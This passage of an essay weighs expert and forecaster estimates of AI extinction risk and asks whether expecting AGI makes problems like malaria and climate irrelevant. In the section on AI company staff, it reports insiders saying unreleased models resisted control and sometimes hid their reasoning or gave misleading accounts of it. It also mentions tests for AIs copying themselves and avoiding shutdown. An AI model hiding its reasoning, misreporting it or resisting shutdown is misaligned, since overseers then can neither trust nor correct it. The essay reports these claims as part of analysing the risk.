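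Yet the worried group gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. If only AI that powerful could cause the catastrophe, then the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists is about 23 percent for the worried group and 0.13 percent for the sceptics, which differ by a factor of about 170.

The institute found four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will be far better than people at everything, how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. AIs' goals and society's response mostly affect the chance of a takeover, so participants probably disagree most about that step. On timing, the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

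The choice of steps can also influence the answer. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a long list of conditions usually makes the final event look unlikely. Someone who thinks extinction requires five things to go wrong, and gives each an 80 percent chance, gets a 33 percent chance of extinction. But the worried group described survival as requiring many things to go right. If there are five such things, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is 33 percent and the chance of extinction is 67 percent.

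### Surveys of AI researchers

In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't give a probability.

The research group AI Impacts asked for one later that year. It wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some gave very large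 numbers.

AI Impacts randomly gave other researchers slightly different questions. The median answer was again 5 percent among those asked about the next 100 years, but 10 percent among those asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster. The wording evidently affected the answers. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 percent of the researchers gave a chance above 10 percent.

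All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent is for extinction alone. AI Impacts admits this in its *FAQ* and adds that some respondents wrote about risks other than extinction. If extinction accounted for a fifth of the median researcher's estimate, its estimated probability would be only 1 percent.

Only 15 percent of those contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little about the social impact of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question. People who choose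 to attend an event on the subject can be far more worried, and the audience at the Harvard event gave an average of about 50 percent before the discussion began.

In 2016, AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5 percent for a similar question about extremely bad outcomes. It ran another survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

### Specialists and superforecasters

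The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who argued in teams and could win money for persuading others. The institute asked separately about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

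The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out.

Forecasters' record on AI progress gives some reason to trust experts more than superforecasters. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while experts had given 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave them 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and the public also underestimated progress most in Todd's October 2026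 scoring. Some other forecasts were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7.

But underestimating progress mostly affects a forecaster's estimate of whether somebody will build a superhuman AI soon. A superforecaster could be wrong about that and still be right that such an AI wouldn't take over, or that some people would survive if it did. When asked to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, but only to about 1 percent. So faster progress should have made them more worried, but still less worried than the experts.

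The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Those questions covered AI, climate technology and weapons, and superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall. We therefore can't tell from accuracy over three years whose estimate for 2100 is better.

### Newer panels

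The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel about AI. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of this happening by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10 percent chance if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

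Such a catastrophe could leave more than 7 billion people alive. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent, a quarter as high. If the same ratio applied to the 2026 panel, its estimates for extinction would be about 0.5 percent with slow progress and 2.5 percent with rapid progress.

| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median |
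|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried specialists, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse, starting by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse, starting by 2100 | 0.12% |
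| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

Another panel used "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of these risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. But *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) explains that a disaster counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, as a single bad hurricane can.

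### What people at AI companies said in 2026

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence that improves itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't dismiss it as fake.

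Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the current risks low.

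Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming than the 5 percent in the 2023 survey, because it covers only the death of everyone within ten years. If he gave a 90 percent chance that superhuman AI arrives in that time and a 25 percent chance that a takeover, if it happened, would kill everyone, he would need to put the chance of a takeover at 44 percent or more to reach his total. So he must think either that a takeover is quite likely or that it would be deadlier than Greenblatt expects.

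Other researchers gave higher figures, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk were the same every year, Williams's figure would mean about 33 percent a year, compared with just over 1 percent a year for a 10 percent risk over a decade. His figure assumes that governments and companies don't act, but they may well do so.

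In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on interviews with more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. The sources described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

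The Axios report doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. Worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so the sources may not represent the companies' staff. Still, the sources have seen models that outside forecasters haven't, and several of their claims concern whether people can control those models. The report is therefore a reason to raise estimates of how likely an AI takeover is, but it gives no new information about whether a takeover would kill everyone.

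### Why experts disagree

Some experts may be sceptical of extinction risk because they haven't heard the arguments for it. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major AI conference, and asked how well they knew certain ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements. Respondents then read one of four passages about AI, chosen at random, and answered the statements again.

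Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs won't have their own goals, that somebody can always switch them off, and that others overstate the danger. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Asked whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Still, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

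Field also found that 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that most goals call for resources and self-preservation. The least worried people were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about them might make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about them. Field's survey included only about ten safety researchers. In AI Impacts' much larger survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates of the risk that were similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. Ignorance therefore seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

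In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied arguments rather than beliefs. They used several language models to break down what guests had said on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, including unstated ones. Two human coders checked a sample from thirty speakers. The researchers then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted.

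The conflicts were mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. LeCun expects defences to improve along with attacks, and thinks a personal AI assistant could block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance with a superintelligence, so safety would require something like software that stays flawless for a century. The study can't show why either man holds his view, because public arguments may differ from private reasons. But it suggests that evidence could help more than appeals to values.

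So far, evidence and discussion have done little to narrow the disagreement. During the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the subject and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' estimates of the risk rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell only from 25 to 20 percent. One of the best short-term questions the institute found was whether independent testers would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups by 2030.

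### Estimates from past cases

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event happened in them. The two groups in the 2023 project began with different classes. The sceptics emphasised how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group considered what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

North America lost roughly 70 percent of its groups of large mammals around the time people spread there, though the climate was also changing. Africa, where people and large animals had evolved together, lost fewer than 20 percent. So even within this reference class, the implied risk of extinction depends on which continent best resembles a world with superintelligence. Some species, such as rats and pigeons, thrived as humans spread.

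Technology is another possible class, and no invention has ever wiped out humanity. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if something hasn't happened in *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). If AI is the eleventh technology that people have seriously feared might end humanity, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8 percent. If AI is the 1,001st major invention, the rule gives about 0.1 percent. Most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters would fit between these two estimates, and we can't tell from the historical record which class is right.

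The record is also biased because people can only examine it if humanity has survived. It would contain no human extinctions even if humanity had been extremely lucky to survive.

### Whether the numbers are useful

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Weather forecasters can estimate the chance of rain from records of thousands of days, but there are no past human extinctions to estimate from. There is also no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk, so in their view the estimates are little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

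Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show which group was right either. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity survives, that will favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1, because their 0.12 percent chance of extinction implies a 99.88 percent chance of survival, and the worried group's 20 percent implies an 80 percent chance.

The way a question asks for a probability can greatly change the answer. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent for extinction. Others, who first saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts doubts that this would happen with researchers, since many of them gave answers well above 5 percent, but nobody knows how large the effect would be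 among experts.

AI can't yet settle how likely extinction is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered AI Impacts' question. But the models learned from human writing, including many of the estimates above, so their answers aren't independent of those estimates. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well these forecasters do on unusual ones.

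AI Impacts replies to the sceptics that guessing is unavoidable, because policies already rely on guesses about the future. Someone who refuses to pay $500 a year to insure a $500,000 house against fire is acting as if the chance of losing it that year is below about 1 in 1,000, even if she has never thought of a number. Likewise, a government that lets companies build superintelligence without restrictions is acting as if the risk is small enough to accept.

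This is a good reason to make estimates openly, but it doesn't make any of them accurate. A decision also implies only that the risk is above or below some threshold, so people can disagree widely about the number and still want to do the same thing. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

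## Whether other problems become irrelevant

The common argument concludes that today's problems don't matter. People who use it often confuse three claims: that other problems don't matter, that work on them is wasted, and that work on AI matters more. The first claim goes much further than the third. Someone can give AI the largest share of a budget without thinking that the rest of the money is wasted.

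Suppose a doctor has one patient with a heart attack and another with a broken arm. She should treat the heart attack first, but the arm still hurts, and setting it would still help. Giving one problem priority doesn't make the other unimportant or make work on it a waste of time. Someone can likewise spend her whole career on AI safety and still think that malaria is terrible and that bed nets prevent it.

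Suppose the premises are true: AGI is coming, and it will either solve today's problems or kill everyone.

### What a deadline does to a benefit

Suppose this transition has the same chance, *h*, of arriving each year, and that it cancels every later benefit of today's work, because a friendly AI would provide those benefits anyway and a misaligned one would leave nobody to receive them. The chance that the transition still hasn't arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ, so a benefit *t* years away keeps that share of its value.

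| Yearly chance of the transition | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 34 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 74% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | almost nothing |

A yearly chance of 3 percent gives even odds that the transition comes within about 23 years, and a yearly chance of 10 percent gives even odds within about six and a half. The last row is for someone who thinks the transition could easily happen next year. The yearly chance should be based on when AGI's effects arrive, so a person who expects AGI in 2028 and a cure for malaria in 2035 should use a lower figure than she would for AGI itself.

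Bed nets do well in this calculation because they work quickly. In August 2026, GiveWell announced its largest grant, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the grant will lead to the distribution of about 92 million nets from 2027 through 2029 and prevent about 67,000 deaths. The nets also wear out quickly. More than 80 percent of babies in the country sleep under a net just after a distribution, but around 50 percent do after two years and 20 percent after three.

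Most of the protection therefore comes soon, and the average death the grant prevents would have happened roughly three years from now. If the transition has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, about 49,000 of the 67,000 deaths would have come before it, and at 3 percent, about 61,000 would have. Even with a 50 percent annual chance, the grant would still prevent about 8,400 deaths before the transition, at about $33,000 each instead of $4,100. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $10 million, so it would be strange to call the money wasted.

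Cutting emissions does much worse, because carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. The benefit of preventing harm in 2060, 34 years from now, keeps 36 percent of its value at a yearly chance of 3 percent, and only 3 percent at a yearly chance of 10 percent. If a tonne of avoided emissions prevented the same amount of harm every year for a century, its total benefit would keep 31 percent of its value at the lower chance and 9 percent at the higher. The common argument is strong here, at least for someone who expects the transition soon. But closing a coal power station also cleans the air next year, and that benefit keeps nearly all its value.

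Eric Schmidt's argument for building data centres despite their emissions is similar. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* quotes him as saying he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. That is a reason to check his estimate of how soon AI will help, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. His bet also depends heavily on the chance that AI will solve the problem in any given year. If that chance is 3 percent, there is a 36 percent chance that AI won't have solved it by 2060, and people would then have to live with the extra emissions as well as the old ones.

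The calculation can also change which present problem someone should work on. Suppose one programme would do 100 units of good a year from now, perhaps by supplying painkillers, and another would do 300 units in 15 years, perhaps by improving schools. If AGI were never coming, the schools would be the better choice. At a yearly chance of 3 percent, they still are, by 190 units to 97. At 10 percent, the painkillers are better, by 90 units to 62. The two are equally good at about 7.5 percent. Someone who believes in short timelines therefore has a good reason to prefer painkillers to schools, but no reason to think that both are useless.

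### Where the calculation goes wrong

A friendly AI can't cure a child who died of malaria in 2027. The calculation leaves this out because it counts rescue and extinction alike, as two ways of cancelling whatever comes later, even though someone whose life is at stake would live in one case and die in the other.

Suppose a net saves a girl who could otherwise expect to live another 60 years, and the transition to AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. If the transition always ended the net's benefit, the net would give her only about 10 more years on average. If half of all transitions were good and a good one let her live out her 60 years, the net would give her about 35 years on average. If a good transition also tripled the time she had left, she would gain about 85 years on average, more than the 60 she would gain if nobody ever built AGI.

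Nardo uses similar reasoning to argue that donors who expect superintelligence should save lives rather than give poor families cash. In his example, $5,000 can either save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria or give a year's salary to each of five families in Kenya. He measures how well a life goes by the logarithm of its total welfare, so doubling a short life counts as much as doubling a long one. He then supposes that superintelligence might arrive in 50 years, extend lives to 1,000 years and make each year 1,000 times better.

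In his model, the cash scores 6.93 and the child's life 2.77 if there is no chance of superintelligence. At a 50 percent chance, the cash scores 3.47 and the child's life 7.46. The child's score rises because surviving now gives her a chance of an enormously long and good life, while the score for the cash falls because a few better decades hardly matter to families who might live a thousand very good years. The two options score equally when the chance is about 25 percent.

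Nardo says he made the numbers up, and his model leaves out extinction. Adding extinction need not change the result. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in 50 years and killed everyone whenever it didn't go well, saving the child would still score higher than the cash as long as the chance of a good outcome was above about 28 percent. A pessimist who put that chance at 10 percent should prefer the cash, but optimists and pessimists alike would still have a reason to help someone in Africa.

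The calculation also leaves out what people suffer while they wait. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), about 4.3 million children under five died in low-income and lower-middle-income countries in 2024. If that rate continued for five years before a friendly AI ended all such deaths, nearly 22 million children would die first. GiveWell calculates that about seven-eighths of the deaths wouldn't happen if children in poorer countries died at the same rate as those in rich ones. So people already know how to prevent roughly 19 million of those 22 million deaths, and nothing the AI did later would undo the parents' grief.

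Other problems can also affect which transition people get. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Ordinary problems, such as war, can do the same. Suppose a war between great powers would raise the chance that AI kills everyone from 5 to 6 percent, because neither side would dare to slow its AI development. With 8.3 billion people alive, that increase amounts to 83 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. A diplomat who prevented the war would have done as much to reduce the danger from AI as almost anyone working on AI.

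Whatever someone already worked on is unlikely to also be one of the best ways to make AGI go well. Curing baldness, for example, probably wouldn't affect how AGI goes at all. Bed nets may affect it a little, by making some countries richer and more stable, but the good reason to buy them is that they stop children from dying.

Even a small doubt about the premises greatly changes the result for distant benefits. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a problem survives the transition, because the AI leaves people in charge or because the problem depends on an agreement that no AI can force. If the transition has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, a benefit 34 years ahead keeps about 32 percent of its value rather than 3 percent. Nearly all of that 32 percent comes from the possibility of an outcome other than the argument's two.

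In 1951, Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways: human extinction, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. He had good reasons to worry about nuclear weapons, but none of the three happened, and in the meantime people eradicated smallpox. A doctor who had read Russell in 1951 and given up vaccination, thinking the world was about to change completely, would have made a terrible decision. Forecasts about AI may still be right, but Russell's failure is a good reason not to stake everything on them.

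### What donors have concluded

Much of the debate about spending has taken place within effective altruism (EA), because many effective altruists give money to both AI safety and global health. In August 2022, a forum thread asked, *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*. Someone who worked for the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity that receives GiveWell's grant, replied that AGI made no difference to their daily job of making net distributions more efficient, because it couldn't help with that yet.

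In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who researches lung disease, uses the common argument's own premises to conclude that problems like malaria become more urgent. He reasons that if superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, he won't be around to help anybody in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need his help that badly. He therefore sees both possibilities as reasons to give generously to global health now, while the money can still do some good.

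Others in the thread disagreed about whether to give the money away or save it. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might do almost all human work without either rescuing or killing anyone. That could leave billions of people without work or savings, and a donor who had saved her money could help them. Tristan Cook thought the most likely outcome was disempowerment or extinction and guessed that money would be useless afterwards. If savings doubled by the time of the transition, and a dollar did as much good then as now, saving would be the better choice only if money had more than a 50 percent chance of still being useful. Maresca's argument implies that the chance is higher than 50 percent, while Cook's guess implies that it is lower.

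Jackson Wagner, another participant, suggested looking for projects that help people now and also improve the transition. He mentioned faster approval of new medicines, better ways of making democratic decisions, and efforts to ease international tensions. Such projects are harder to evaluate than bed nets, but they allow a donor who is unsure about AGI to avoid relying entirely on one forecast.

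The largest practical test came in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a funder that spends heavily on both AI risk and global health. In July, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from the $175 million it had promised for that year. Coefficient Giving did this mainly because it expected donors to have far more money in the coming years. Those donors will probably fund the best opportunities, so each dollar should save more lives now than later, and charities need time to grow before they can use larger sums.

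AI was a secondary reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that it reduces the need for global health donations, so it wants to spend a fixed pot of health money faster. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) put $212 million into the $276 million grant for nets. This was its largest grant ever to a charity that fights malaria, and it came from a funder that takes the possibility of transformative AI very seriously. The grant is only modest evidence about what short timelines imply, because the funder's staff don't all agree on how soon such AI will arrive and most of the increase had other causes. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who believe in AGI must give up on malaria.

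As well as making it sensible to spend faster, the prospect of AGI can make work on some ordinary problems more valuable. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from June 2026, offers $10 million to $30 million for work that prepares for AI, particularly in poor countries. If AI produces many new drugs, those countries will need trial sites and regulators who can approve the results, and both take years to set up. Some countries may also lose the call-centre and software jobs they were counting on, along with the taxes those workers pay, so one suggested project would redesign tax systems in advance.

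Chris Conrad, who gives grants for alternatives to meat, thinks most funders outside AI haven't done nearly enough to plan for AGI. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026), he puts the chance of AGI or something similarly transformative arriving in the next one to six years at 50 percent or more. He compares the situation with the 2024 US election, when Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning but health and climate funders mostly failed to prepare for his victory. Trump's government then cut much of the foreign aid and climate spending they had relied on.

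Conrad wants funders to ask what would hold their field back if science suddenly became much faster. If AI soon works out how to grow meat cheaply without animals, the main obstacle might be laws that ban its sale, so campaigning on those laws looks better than paying for more laboratory work. He also thinks funders should look for unusual projects that would be enormously valuable if AGI came early, and learn enough about AI to notice a turning point early enough to act, as some people noticed COVID in February 2020. One commenter liked the emphasis on projects that make sense whether AGI comes early or late, because a funder can choose those without knowing when AGI will arrive.

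Conrad wrote his post quickly and was only about 70 percent confident in some version of its main claim, but his advice doesn't require much confidence. Suppose preparing for AGI would take a tenth of a funder's budget and make the rest twice as useful if AGI came soon. Preparing would be worth it if the chance of AGI coming soon was above about 11 percent.

### Whether work on AI matters more

A commenter, Dicentra, found it odd that Conrad had come to expect AGI so soon without asking whether he and his readers should leave their fields to work on AI. Conrad agreed that they should consider it. He had written for people who weren't planning to move, and he admitted that his advice might still be a form of denial. But he thought an AI funder would usually do better to hire someone who had spent years working at an AI nonprofit than someone who had spent those years learning about chickens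 or vaccines.

Whether the next dollar should go to AI safety depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose an extra $1 billion lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 830,000 people on average, at about $1,200 each, which is considerably cheaper than saving lives with bed nets. If it lowered the chance by only 0.0001 points, it would save 8,300 people on average, at about $120,000 each, and bed nets would save far more people for the same money. The cost per life saved would be equal at a reduction of roughly 0.003 points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so donors have to judge which projects are likely to help.

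Work on AI could also backfire. People worried about the dangers of AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since done a great deal to speed up AI. On the other hand, the calculation counts only people alive now. Preventing extinction would be worth far more on the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people.

AI may well matter more than other problems. Billions of lives are at stake, so even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth a lot, and few people work on it compared with global health. But the common argument doesn't show this, because work on AI safety would be as useless as any other work if extinction were certain, and unnecessary if a friendly AI were certain. AI safety is worth funding because neither outcome is certain and people can still change the odds.

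It also would not follow that everyone should work on AI. The first few hundred people in a field can take the most promising projects, and the hundred-thousandth is likely to add much less. A malaria specialist with 20 years of experience might be a mediocre AI researcher. If most malaria specialists left, malaria deaths would rise sharply, and each remaining specialist's work would become more valuable.

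### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

People who believe in AGI might wrongly neglect other problems. Critics of extinction talk accuse them of making everyone else neglect those problems too, especially the harm that AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks and disinformation. The paper also objects, on behalf of poorer countries, that rich people who treat extinction as the most important risk can end up "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

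AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes the case in more detail. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI poses long-term risks but object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They argue that if someone multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, nothing that affects only the present can outweigh the result. A violation of somebody's rights drops out of the calculation, partly because it is hard to express as a number. They also say that the probabilities are opinions rather than measured frequencies.

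The paper argues that AI companies benefit from this way of thinking. A company can present itself as responsible by worrying about superintelligence, which draws attention away from how it treats workers, voters or the people who live near its data centres. The paper also argues that violations of rights could lead to disaster. They weaken democracy, which makes it harder for countries to cooperate, and without cooperation countries can't deal with an existential threat.

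That last argument is good, but if it is right, protecting rights also reduces the risk of extinction, so the two concerns don't have to compete. The objection to infinite numbers is fair, but a 1 percent chance of extinction is important even without counting future generations, because it amounts to an expected 83 million deaths among people alive today. A decision-maker can care about that risk and still refuse to violate anyone's rights to reduce it.

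In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the world is "big enough for multiple issues" and that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats too. They think superintelligence is different because companies are spending enormous sums to build it, whereas nobody pays engineers millions of dollars a year to create a supervirus. They argue that the danger from AI is urgent, but they say explicitly that they don't want people to ignore other issues. So even two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject don't endorse the common argument's conclusion that other problems become irrelevant.

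They also write that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. If that means a chance of just over half, spread evenly over 18 years, the risk is about 4 percent a year. A benefit three years away, like that of a typical bed net, would then keep nearly 90 percent of its value. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger may come much sooner, but the yearly risk would have to exceed 20 percent for the benefit to lose half its value.

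Their reply shows that a person can care about both kinds of danger, but not that people do, and critics could still be right about the effect of heavy news coverage of extinction. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this effect in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

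Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the groups would read similar prose. Participants then rated various outcomes. In the third experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

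Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. In the third experiment, they rose by 0.12 points, too small a change to be convincing given how many comparisons the researchers made.

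One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points. Participants in the third experiment consistently thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

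*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, considers the finding more believable because Hoes doesn't seem to sympathise with people who fear extinction. She called such fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. The post argues that worries about AI usually reinforce each other, which is plausible, since someone who has just read that AI companies can't control their products has more reason to worry about what those products do in a hospital or a court.

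However, reading five headlines is very different from following the news for years. Participants can also give two problems eight points each, while a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to research funding, regulation and the political agenda.

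Even campaigners whose only aim is to prevent extinction may have good reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

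AlgorithmWatch points to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given to AI safety. In 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about three times that amount to GiveWell's health programmes, so its concern about AI evidently hasn't stopped it from funding malaria prevention. But AlgorithmWatch is mainly worried about discrimination, surveillance and the power of technology companies, and money for malaria doesn't help with those. To find out whether work on these problems has lost funding to work on extinction risk, researchers would have to compare what donors and governments spent on it before and after 2023, when extinction risk became a prominent subject.

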